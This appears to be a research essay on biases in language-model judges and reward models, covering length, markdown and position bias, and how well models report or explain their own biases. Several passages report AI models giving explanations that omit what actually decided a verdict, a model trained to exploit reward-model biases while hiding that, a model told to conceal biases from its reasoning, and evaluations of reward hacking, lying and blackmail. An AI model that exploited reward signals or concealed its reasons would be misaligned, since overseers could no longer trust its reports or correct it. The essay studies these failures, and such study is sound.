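The account also fits some data better than others. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample, human labels were related to length much as they were in the controlled test, where people mostly rejected the longer answer. Reward models trained on this collection still favoured length, so raters simply liking long answers cannot be the whole explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that models may use length as a sign of comprehensiveness, which would work well for answers that are long because they are thorough but badly for padded ones.

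Format bias may begin before any rater compares two answers, when models learn to predict text. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) points out that much of the well-structured writing in training data comes from sites that use markdown, such as GitHub and Stack Exchange, though nobody outside the developers knows the exact proportion. A model trained on this text could come to associate markdown with careful technical writing.

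There is less evidence about how the preference gets from a reward model into a language model's judgments of answers. Training on a reward that favours length encourages the model to write long answers, because they score better. The studies of answer length do not settle whether the same training also makes it prefer other models' long answers.

### Removing length from a reward model

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests for length bias using school mathematics problems, where an answer can become longer without becoming less correct. For each problem, the researchers collected a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a verbose correct answer. The concise answers averaged 171 words and the verbose ones 477. A reward model with no length bias should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct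 answer is concise or verbose.

All five reward models failed this test, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, responded more to length than to correctness. It often ranked the verbose correct answer above the incorrect one, but did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise. Several newer models penalised verbosity and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected it.

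The researchers then removed the length signal from inside the models. Just before a reward model scores an answer, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. They averaged these lists over verbose correct answers and over concise ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to length one, the result is a direction, p, along which long and short answers differ. They then removed the part of each answer's representation that lies along this direction:

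h_new = h − (p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the representation h extends along the length direction p. Suppose two answers have the same content, but the short one has a value of 1 along p and the long one a value of 3. A reward model that adds half a point per unit scores the long answer one point higher, while a model that subtracts half a point per unit scores it one point lower. The correction sets both values to 0 and removes the difference in either case, so it can correct both models that reward length and models that penalise it.

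The correction reduced the length gaps on the mathematics problems without lowering accuracy on concise answers. On RewardBench 2, a general test of whether reward models rank the better answer higher, average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful loss because it is within a 5-point margin. That margin is generous, about as wide as the gap between the first and fifth models on the test's leaderboard, but the 0.8-point drop is small.

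They also tested the correction in a setting closer to actual use, where a reward model picks the best of 64 candidate answers. On math problems not used in the earlier steps, the average correlation between reward and length among answers to the same problem fell in size from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Different measures of length bias can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that penalised verbosity in mathematics, still tended to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27. The correction raised this to 0.31, as one would expect from removing a penalty.

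The models' tendency to agree with users was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss. Length seems easier to separate from the models' assessment of quality than agreement does.

### Detail, padding and the four tests

Detail and clear layout often help readers, and a model can sincerely say so, whereas coming first in a shuffled list does not make an answer better. Preferences for long and formatted answers can therefore partly pass the four tests of isolation. A model can judge that detail improves an answer and cite it as a reason, as GPT-4 did in the etiquette case. It can also describe itself as caring about thorough, readable answers.

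These preferences also affect more of a model's behaviour than position bias does. Training that rewards length changes how a model writes, so the same tendency can appear in its own answers and in its judgments of other answers. By Schwitzgebel's measure, this makes the tendency a broader disposition, more like Juliet's bias than the trembling of the man on the glass floor.

But the model endorses detail and clarity, which are not the same as length and markdown. Lukassen and colleagues instructed the judge to consider depth and level of detail while ignoring length. These instructions are consistent, because a general belief that detail is good supports choosing a longer answer only if the extra words contain detail. In a well-made padding pair they do not, so the belief doesn't support choosing the longer one.

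A judge might choose a padded answer because it mistakes the padding for detail, or because it favours length regardless of content. Similarly, a teacher who values thorough essays might give a high mark to a long one. If she lowers the mark when a colleague points out that the last three pages repeat the first three, she had misapplied something she values. If she agrees about the repetition but keeps the mark, her regard for thoroughness no longer explains her grading.

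Soumik's results suggest that judges may prefer long answers partly because they mistake length for quality. Asking GPT-4o to reason first raised its padding score from −0.04 to +0.26, perhaps because searching for merits makes elaboration look like thoroughness. The truncation test cannot confirm this explanation, because a judge that chose only by length would also pick the complete answer.

The preference for markdown is also somewhat sensitive to reasons. Claude Sonnet 4's markdown score was +1.00 on mathematics and factual questions but 0.00 on creative writing, where headings and bullet points are usually less helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from +1.00 on mathematics to +0.25 on creative writing. Each score is based on only ten questions, and the models might have learned to associate markdown with technical subjects regardless of whether it helps readers. Still, a preference for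 useful layout would produce roughly this pattern.

This support also requires the judge to take the reader into account. The judge processes the asterisks around a phrase rather than seeing bold type, so formatting does not make the answer visually easier for it to read. If it prefers markdown in a reply that will be displayed as raw symbols, concern for the reader's convenience does not explain the preference.

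Each preference is isolated only to the extent that it persists when the model's own reasons for it do not apply. To check this for length, a tester could ask a judge to list every point found only in the longer answer before choosing between the two. If the judge lists nothing and still picks the longer answer, its belief in the value of detail does not support the verdict. The tester could then apply the fourth test, whether the model defends its preference when shown the evidence. If the judge gives a new reason, such as that repetition helps readers remember, the tester could check whether it also advises writers to repeat themselves.

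Fein and colleagues removed a length signal from reward models while leaving most of the models' ability to rank answers intact, which makes it plausible that part of the preference for length is separate from the assessment of quality. Their results cannot show that this part lacks rational support, because these reward models produce scores without reasons. Evidence for that has to come from judges that can explain their choices. If a judge tells writers to cut repetition, finds nothing new in the longer answer and still chooses it, its own judgments count against that preference.

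## The reasons models give for choices that order decided

A language model judging answers can give reasons for its verdict even when the order of the answers decided it. Psychologists studied the same situation in people decades ago and still disagree about whether the explanations people gave were wrong. Their dispute can help us interpret models' explanations.

### Identical stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe two studies they ran in shops under the guise of a consumer survey. In one, 378 passers-by compared four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Each person chose the item they thought was the best quality and then explained why. The researchers had tried and failed to influence these choices through the smell of the garments, but they noticed that people heavily favoured the item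 on the far right. With the stockings, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one.

Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected it, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices. When people explain a choice, they rely on general beliefs about what could plausibly cause it. They cite quality to explain why they preferred one pair of stockings, because quality seems like a plausible cause and position doesn't.

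Another of their studies fits this account. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them questions such as to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the average rate of the targeted answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. They instead said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But this agreement was a poor guide to the real effect. For some targets nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs had influenced.

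### Whether the shoppers were mistaken

The shoppers' denials may have been partly right. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, repeat a reply that Smith and Miller first made in 1978. People usually examined the stockings from left to right. Suppose a shopper prefers each new pair to the one before it unless the new pair is worse. With identical stockings, every comparison is a tie, so she switches each time and ends with the rightmost pair. Position affected only the order in which she examined the stockings. She could therefore correctly report that she chose by quality and deny that position influenced her. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

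This reply doesn't make the shoppers' explanations fully accurate. A shopper could compare quality just as carefully but keep the earlier pair unless the next one was better, and she would then end up with the leftmost pair. Her judgments of quality would be the same under either rule, so they alone cannot explain why she took the pair on the right. She was also wrong to say that this pair was the best.

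*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in *Philosophy* about the stockings study, argues that the proper object of introspection is the decision process itself, and that sceptics are wrong to expect the shoppers' reports to reveal the psychological causes of that process. On this view, a shopper might accurately report that she compared the stockings for quality without knowing why the comparison favoured one pair.

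It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary choices. A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review calls the stocking study an invitation to confabulate, or make up an explanation without intending to deceive. No pair was better than another, so any reason a shopper gave was bound to be wrong. Concluding from this that people generally misreport their reasons would be like testing colour vision in dim light. More recent evidence partly supports this more optimistic view of people's self-reports. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports five studies comparing people's accounts of how they chose with the process a computational model inferred from their choices. Accuracy varied widely, but people were often highly accurate, and more so than informed observers.

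The two sides disagree about whether people know what causes their choices, but both can agree that the shoppers did not think stockings were better for being on the right. Even a shopper who knew nothing about the causes of her choice could have told the interviewer that she liked things on the right, and none did.

### Patterns in the example answers

In an early study of language models, Turpin and colleagues (2023) used prompts in which the answer to every solved example was A. This made the models more likely to answer A to new questions, but their step-by-step explanations likewise did not mention the pattern. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) describes such explanations as rationalising a choice without revealing the manipulation.

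The models had an honest reason available, which was that all the earlier answers were A, and left it out.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) sets out a way to measure this with medical questions. Three solved examples, all with the correct answer at B, precede a new question whose correct answer is either at B or elsewhere. If it is elsewhere, a model that follows the pattern will get the question wrong. The researchers measure how far the examples move the model's answers towards B and, separately, how many explanations acknowledge position. Both figures are necessary because an explanation that omits position is misleading only if position affected the answer.

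### Two experiment designs in both orders

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, October 2026) gives a much fuller picture of what recent models write when order affects their choices. It uses 1,858 pairs of experiment designs built from published machine learning papers. One design in each pair describes an experiment from the paper, and the other is the same text with an edit that introduces a flaw, such as letting test data leak into training. A typical design is about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes only 2% of it. The models had to reason about both designs, choose the more methodologically sound one and rate their confidence as high, medium or low. Each model saw every pair in both orders.

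Unlike the stockings, the items in these pairs really differ, so a judge can cite a true difference between them. Reviewers with graduate-level training in machine learning checked a sample, and the researchers estimate from it that 86% of the pairs are valid.

Ebadian and colleagues report two kinds of accuracy. Per-order accuracy counts every verdict separately, so guessing would score 50%. Both-orders accuracy counts a pair only if the model picks the sound design both times, so guessing would score 25%. They are related as follows:

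per-order accuracy = both-orders accuracy + ½ × share of pairs right in exactly one order

Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 66% on the first measure and 43% on the second, so it was right in exactly one order on about 2 × (66 − 43) = 46% of the pairs. This agrees with the reported count of 871 pairs, or 47%. It chose the flawed design both times on only about one pair in ten. The newer Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of the pairs.

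The fall from 66% to 43% is weaker evidence of position bias than it looks. A judge that ignored order and picked the sound design at random 66% of the time would be right in both orders on about 44% of pairs (0.66 × 0.66). Ebadian and colleagues ran each order only once per model, so chance must account for some of the inconsistency. They had also removed pairs that several models solved in both orders, so the remaining comparisons were harder than a typical sample. The better evidence is that the inconsistency was usually one-sided. When a model was right in only one order, that order often had the sound design first, whereas chance would have split these cases about evenly.

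In one pair, the model treated the same feature as a defect in one order and a strength in the other. The flawed design left certain failures out of a win-rate calculation. When the sound design came first, the model wrote that this exclusion "raises a red flag". When the flawed design came first, it wrote that the exclusion dealt with the problem perfectly and isolated the effect under study.

### Reasons that were real but depended on order

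A model that chose a design only because it came first might give any plausible reason for the choice. To test for this, Ebadian and colleagues examined every case in which a model was right in only one order, using its reasoning from that order. Claude Opus 4.7 compared the reasoning with a description of the planted flaw, which the original model had not been given. It marked a case as an exact match only if the reasoning identified the altered feature, how it had changed and why the change was a flaw.

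The table shows results for seven of the 19 models.

| Model | Pairs right in only one order | Share of all pairs | Exact match with the planted flaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 871 | 47% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 605 | 33% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 563 | 30% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 438 | 24% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 435 | 23% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 | 14% | 90.4% |
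| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 258 | 14% | 86.4% |

Across the 19 models, 85.5% of 8,781 cases were exact matches. In nearly all the rest, the model criticised the right feature for a different reason. It found no flaw in only eight cases. Two other models rechecked a sample of the exact matches, and one agreed with 99% of them and the other with 91%.

Part of this success was easy, because the texts of the two designs differ so little that almost any careful comparison will mention the altered feature. Explaining correctly why the alteration is a flaw is harder, and Opus 4.6 did so in 92% of these cases despite having more of them than any other model. Its reasons for choosing the sound design were good, but it didn't find them, or didn't give them enough weight, when the designs came in the other order.

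The audit does not show that these reasons produced the choice. A model that initially leans towards the first design might check the second more closely for faults, and it would find a real one whenever the flawed design came second. Ebadian and colleagues say they have no clear explanation, but they suggest that reading the flawed design first may distort how the model judges the sound one. On both accounts, order affects the choice by changing the reasoning.

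Ebadian and colleagues found support for this by taking the pairs that a model got right in both orders and comparing its two responses. When the sound design came second, several models reported lower confidence and wrote more reasoning. The pattern was strongest in Anthropic's Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5 and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini reported high confidence every time, so its ratings were uninformative. For five models, including Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the reasoning was also longer on pairs where confidence stayed the same, so the extra reasoning may not explain the lower confidence.

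In these models, the reasoning before the choice of A or B differed in length between the two orders. If order had affected only the final choice, the reasoning should have been about equally long in both. The models' position bias is therefore not causally isolated from the rest of their reasoning. It also affects their stated confidence and, in the win-rate example, whether they treat a feature as a fault.

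But the bias still lacks rational support. The model's case for the sound design is that the other one has a confounded comparison or a leak in its data, not that the sound one came first. Ebadian and colleagues also studied the reasoning behind wrong choices and describe seven recurring failures:

- relying on a memory, often false, of the original paper
- treating common practice as proof of soundness
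- repeating the flawed design's own justification
- treating added detail as rigour
- noticing faults in both designs but misjudging which one is decisive
- giving opposite arguments in different settings or orders
- applying a real methodological principle wrongly

The researchers did not notice a pattern of models saying they preferred a design because it came first. They did not count mentions of order, though, so a few explanations might have included one.

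Two of these failures are biases that the models do give reasons for. One model favoured a flawed design partly because the design disclosed its procedure, which the model called preferable to leaving the procedure unspecified. Another wrote that following common practice mattered for methodological soundness. These reasons are poor in context, but they connect the choice to a general view of what makes research good. In the same set of explanations, the models openly defend their preference for detail but apparently not their tendency to favour the option listed first.

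### Whether more reasoning weakens the effect

If position bias works through reasoning, more reasoning could either correct it or give it more chances to affect the choice. On *Tampered ML*, every model with adjustable reasoning effort was right in both orders more often at higher effort, though the gains shrank at the upper end. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) concludes that judges that reason first seem better able to disregard order and length. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the small models' position bias grew or reversed when they reasoned, but they were choosing portfolios with no correct answer. *Tampered ML* has a flaw to find, and finding it usually settles the comparison.

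Ebadian and colleagues also told Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 896 of the harder pairs, that one design contained a deliberate flaw and asked which one. Both models were right in both orders more often than in the ordinary comparison, and naming the type of flaw helped further. The models could evidently find many flaws that they had previously missed or discounted.

Scoring each design separately, which removes order, lowered every model's accuracy by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 4.6, which had the strongest position bias, lost the least accuracy.

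### Labels that explanations leave out

Explanations also omit influences that are easier to mention than order. Marioriyad and colleagues attached labels to 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each pair, then checked whether the labels changed the verdict and whether the models mentioned the labels. Some labels described the author as a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. Others dated the text to 1950 or 2025.

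On the everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. For Gemini, the figures were 58% and 42%. GPT-4o also chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labeled as written by an expert and the other as coming from an unknown source, but 44% of the time when those labels were swapped. Neither model mentioned the labels in any of its explanations, which cited clarity, fluency or completeness.

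The researchers swapped the labels but kept the answers in place, so their results don't establish whether order affected the choices. On the short stories, for instance, GPT-4o picked the first story between 61% and 78% of the time whatever the labels were. That might be position bias, or the first stories might have been better.

The format also made the omission likely. The judge had to name its choice and then briefly explain why that answer was better, with correctness and clarity as the criteria. The explanation came after the choice, so it could not have influenced the choice, whereas *Tampered ML* had models reason before they chose. Asking for a brief explanation also encourages a judge to list the answer's merits.

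In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for unmentioned influences. They had seven models decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. One language model proposed features that might matter, and another rewrote each application to add or remove the feature. They called a feature an unverbalised bias if it shifted decisions by a statistically reliable amount and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. These features included gender, ethnicity, religion, fluency in a language and formality of tone. Most shifted approval rates by about two to six percentage points.

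In one example, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. It never cited religion. This closely resembles the win-rate example from *Tampered ML*, in which a model also reached opposite decisions by describing the same fact in opposite ways.

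However, a single pair like this doesn't show that religion decided the outcome. The statistical test shows that religion affected decisions across the 2,500 applications, but the approval rate was only 3.7 points higher for adherents of minority religions. Each application received one response per version, and some decisions would have changed by chance. In those cases, the reasoning omitted nothing by leaving out religion.

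Religion and gender also differ from order, which adds no words to a prompt. They appear in the application as words that a model can quote, and some people would defend giving them weight in an admissions decision. The two studies show that models can omit influences from their explanations even when the prompt states them outright, which makes it less surprising that they leave out order. The studies don't show how often explanations mention order, or whether models would endorse a preference for first place.

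### What silence in an explanation proves

A model might value a feature and still not mention it. If a prompt asks which experiment is sounder, or says to ignore order, a model that preferred whichever option came first would have reason to leave that preference out of its explanation. People do the same when they hire a friend and give only the professional reasons.

The label experiment contains a possible case of this. It is reasonable to trust an answer more because an expert wrote it, and GPT-4o might well say so if asked about expertise in general, but its explanations didn't mention the expert label. So a feature can influence a choice and have some support in the model's other judgments, yet still be missing from the explanation.

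Arcuschin and colleagues also instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain features and, in half the cases, to keep this out of its reasoning. Their method, which flags only influences that the reasoning rarely cites, detected 85% of the biases it was told to hide. The model therefore usually acted on the preference it was given without mentioning it.

The number of explanations that don't mention first place matters only if a model that valued first place would sometimes mention it. If such a model would mention it in 10% of its explanations, the chance of 50 in a row without a mention would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so 50 such explanations would be strong evidence that the model did not value first place. If the model would never mention it, because of an instruction or the way the prompt frames the task, even 50,000 such explanations would be no evidence.

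There are two reasons to think the chance of a mention is not zero. Models mention biases that reflect badly on their judgment, as when they praised a flawed design for its detail or its conventional methods. They also differ in how often they mention sensitive features. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. If models valued first place roughly as they value detail, at least some of them would probably mention it occasionally.

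A model can mention a feature without treating it as a reason for its choice, though. In admissions decisions, Grok cited an applicant's background as a point in favour because it added diversity. In loan decisions, it mentioned the background but called it irrelevant to the finances. Arcuschin and colleagues count both as mentions, which suits their aim of finding hidden influences. A test for isolation would have to separate them, because only the first gives the background as a reason for the choice.

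Nisbett and Wilson's theory holds that people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly lead someone to make them. If so, their explanations are poor evidence about causes but fairly good evidence about what they consider a sensible reason. The same may be true of models, which learned from a great deal of human writing about why one thing is better than another. A model with no access to the causes of its verdict would then cite whatever it generally treats as a merit. Since models' explanations don't mention that an option came first, this suggests that they don't treat coming first as a merit. The inference is weaker for features that a model has learned not to discuss, such as race, but there is no obvious taboo against saying that one prefers the first item in a list.

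A method from Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, could provide better evidence than silence alone. They call a judge cue-invariant if changing an irrelevant cue alters neither its verdict nor its explanation. To measure the change in the explanation, they look at cases where the verdict stays the same and convert each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The change is then

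δ = (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2

where 0 means that the two explanations match and 1 means that they are as different as possible. Their cues are labels and badges, and they randomise the order of the texts to keep position out of the results. But a tester could use the same measure with order as the cue, provided that the comparison ignored the letters A and B, which change places in a swap.

Tapwal and colleagues also had judges write notes on each text, with quotations as evidence, before stating any preference. The judges could not revise the notes and had to base their scores on them alone. This made verdicts and explanations markedly less sensitive to the labels. If the method were applied to order, a judge that counted first place as a merit could write that down before choosing. The notes would also help locate the bias. If a swap changes the verdict but not the notes, order affects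 how the judge weighs the merits it has found. If the notes change too, order has already affected which merits the judge finds.

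## What models say about their own biases

Models rarely mention order when they explain a particular verdict, but a tester can also ask them about order directly. A model might reply with any of three statements:

- a general claim, such as "language models often favour the first answer"
- a self-report, such as "I often favour the first answer"
- an endorsement, such as "I care which answer comes first"

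A model can say that language models have position bias without knowing anything about itself, because researchers have been publishing this claim for years. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues wrote that most of the language models they tested as judges favoured the first position, and later models may have learned this from their training text. Even if a model accurately reports its own position bias, the report would support calling the bias a value only if the model endorsed it.

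A model's self-report can also be a general claim about language models put in the first person. In *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned heavily towards the second summary. If its self-report for that task were "I tend to favour the first answer", it would repeat a common finding about language models and get the model's own bias backwards. Because models lean in different directions, asking a model which position it favours is a good way to check whether its self-report reflects its own behaviour.

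A model's denial of bias can be equally uninformative. Testers often tell judge models to ignore the order and length of answers, as in *TrustJudge* (2025), a study of inconsistent verdicts. A judge that then denies being influenced by either may only be repeating its instructions.

### Self-reports that would fit any model

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models' descriptions of their own behaviour are specific to them. Its nine evaluations covered demographic bias, giving in to pushback, factual knowledge, reward hacking (here, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points), misuse of tools under pressure, breaking company policy, handing customers over to a human, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The study included six small and mid-sized models and three leading ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each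 with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the pushback test, for example, the conditions are school or university subjects. The researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in each subject when the user insisted on another, then asked the model to predict these rates. The correlation between predicted and actual rates would be 1 if the predictions tracked the differences between subjects perfectly, and about 0 if the predictions were unrelated to those differences.

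The researchers also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the model being tested. The table shows the average correlations.

| Information in the question | Model's answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Other models' average answer about themselves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
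| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Seeing the test items improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. When the model saw the items, the difference between its self-predictions and its generic predictions was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03). The self-predictions also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as the model's own (+0.27). Averaging the other models' actual behaviour gave a correlation of +0.53.

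Part of the weakness comes from models denying the behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject, and a constant prediction like this scores zero. When models had only a description of the situation, they also predicted rates of the harmful behaviours about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

These correlations measure whether a model's self-reports identify the subjects in which it gives in most. A model could fail at this and still report accurately how often it gives in overall. But the self-reports were little better than the generic answers at estimating the overall rate, missing it by 25 percentage points on average, compared with 27.

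Neither position bias nor length bias was among the nine behaviours. Blandfort and Pawar swapped the order of options in some of their questions, but only to keep position from distorting the results, so their findings apply to position bias only by imperfect analogy. They estimate that about 4% of the reliable variation in factual accuracy was specific to the individual model, compared with about 97% for breaking company policy. Position bias is probably closer to breaking company policy, because its direction varies so much between models. If so, general knowledge about models would be a poor guide to any one model's position bias, and a model that correctly predicted its own would be drawing on more than that knowledge.

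In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own answers usually did so better than other models trained on the same information. They had no such advantage when predicting their susceptibility to bias. Llama 70B was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, reached 76.5%. The study also found no advantage for bias from other people's opinions, but it did not test order bias.

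The nearest evidence on length concerns how models write. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire about habits such as adding unrequested detail, and compared their answers with samples of their writing. Each model described itself very consistently over 30 repetitions, but self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. Its correlation with human ratings of verbosity was higher, at 0.40, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported responsiveness, which includes structuring answers well, correlated at 0.09 with the amount of markdown.

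The verbosity scale covers disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help as well as length, so it could capture aspects of style that a word count misses. A model may also write long answers without favouring them when it judges. But counting words is a better way to find out whether a model writes long answers than asking it.

### Trained tendencies that models can report

Other experiments show models reporting tendencies that no one has described to them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of choices that were, for instance, consistently risk-seeking or consistently risk-averse. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the models could then report the new tendency with significant accuracy, although nothing in the prompt hinted at it. A model could not have copied the report from published descriptions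 of itself, because the tendency was new. But training a model to take risks might also have made it more likely to call itself a risk-taker, without any introspection.

Plunkett and colleagues asked for more detail. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, and the character took the option with the higher total:

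total = weight₁ × attribute₁ + … + weight₅ × attribute₅

Suppose, with just two attributes, that Macbeth gives natural light a weight of +80 and floor area a weight of −40. A condo that scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for area gets 72 − 32 = 40. One that scores 0.6 for light and 0.1 for area gets 48 − 4 = 44, so Macbeth takes the darker, smaller one. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights, and common sense would not help them guess that Macbeth dislikes space.

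After training, the researchers used a fresh set of choices to estimate how heavily each model weighted each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report these weights. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before this training, the same models' reports had almost no correlation with those estimated weights (0.10 and −0.01).

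The researchers then trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Accuracy also improved for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues put the best result for people at about 0.80.

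These results seem to conflict with those of Blandfort and Pawar, but the tasks differ. Plunkett and colleagues asked models how heavily they weighed different factors in one kind of choice, and had just trained many of those weights into the models. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would behave in certain ways across varied situations, some of them embarrassing. The models in the condo experiment were also answering as Macbeth, so their reports are not straightforwardly about themselves.

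The design would extend easily to position bias. A tester could make "listed first" a sixth attribute, with a weight of +50 for Macbeth and −50 for another character, and see whether the model reports these weights. The tester could then ask the model about the position bias it ordinarily shows as a judge.

Success would show that the model can report the influence of order, which is part of what Stich means by access. It would also make the model's explanations more informative. At present, a judge may leave order out of its explanation because it lacks information about how order affected its verdict. If it could report that influence when asked but still never cited an answer's position as a merit, lack of information would no longer explain the omission.

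An accurate self-report would not show that the model endorses its bias. "First place has a weight of +50 in my choices" describes an influence. To find out whether the model approves of that influence, the tester would have to ask how much weight first place *should* have. A judge that answers "+50" to the question about its choices and "none" to the question about what is right has accurately reported the bias and rejected it.

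Training a model to report its biases can still leave most of them unreported. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. They tested it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Across 100 questions, the model admitted to 16 of the behaviours with the add-on and 2 without it. It never said that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model.

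The add-on worked less well on behaviours the model already had when the researchers trained the add-on. The model described these in 8% to 10% of its replies, compared with 22% to 26% when the researchers introduced the same behaviours afterwards. Position bias is usually present before such training. The add-on also made models report behaviours they did not have, so a report of position bias would be little evidence of the bias unless unbiased models reported it less often.

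Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models became better at the predictions they had practised, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

A model trained to report its biases accurately may not be introspecting. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their answers. Each model improved, but the other model predicted its answers just as well after training on the same data. This result matters more for whether models can introspect than for whether they value first place, since Juliet could learn of her bias from a table of her own grades and would still have to decide what she thought of it.

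### Telling a judge what it chose

We know of no published test in which researchers ask a judge model to predict its own position or length bias, or show it two of its own verdicts that conflict because the order of the answers was reversed. The closest experiments tell a judge model something about a verdict and record what it does next.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026; not the Wu of the theorem about order) adapted choice blindness, a method from psychology in which the experimenter secretly swaps what a person has chosen. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers, and on some trials the next page showed the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many then justified the answer they had rejected.

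Wu then had 15 language models choose between answers and explain their choices, before falsely telling them they had preferred the other answer and asking for more detail. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, said it preferred one answer because it steered the discussion towards a solution, and called the other unhelpful and repetitive. After Wu told it that it had chosen the second answer, it praised that answer as focused and clear and called its real choice a confusing tangent.

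The models that objected to the false statements could reread the explanation in their first reply. When that reply contained only a letter, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. Wu treats this as evidence that models match text instead of monitoring themselves, but only four of the 15 models accepted significantly more false statements, and six still detected nearly every one.

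Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly named the model's choice but said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider, the typical model gave way 91.4% of the time. A judge that apologises for position bias when a tester points it out may be giving way to the tester, regardless of the evidence.

In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) used a separate model to check each judge model's verdict for bias. If it flagged possible position bias, length bias or one of two other biases, it wrote out its reasoning. The judge then received this reasoning and judged again. With one version of this detector, accuracy rose by 18.5% on average across eight judges and four biases, and consistency rose by 10.9%.

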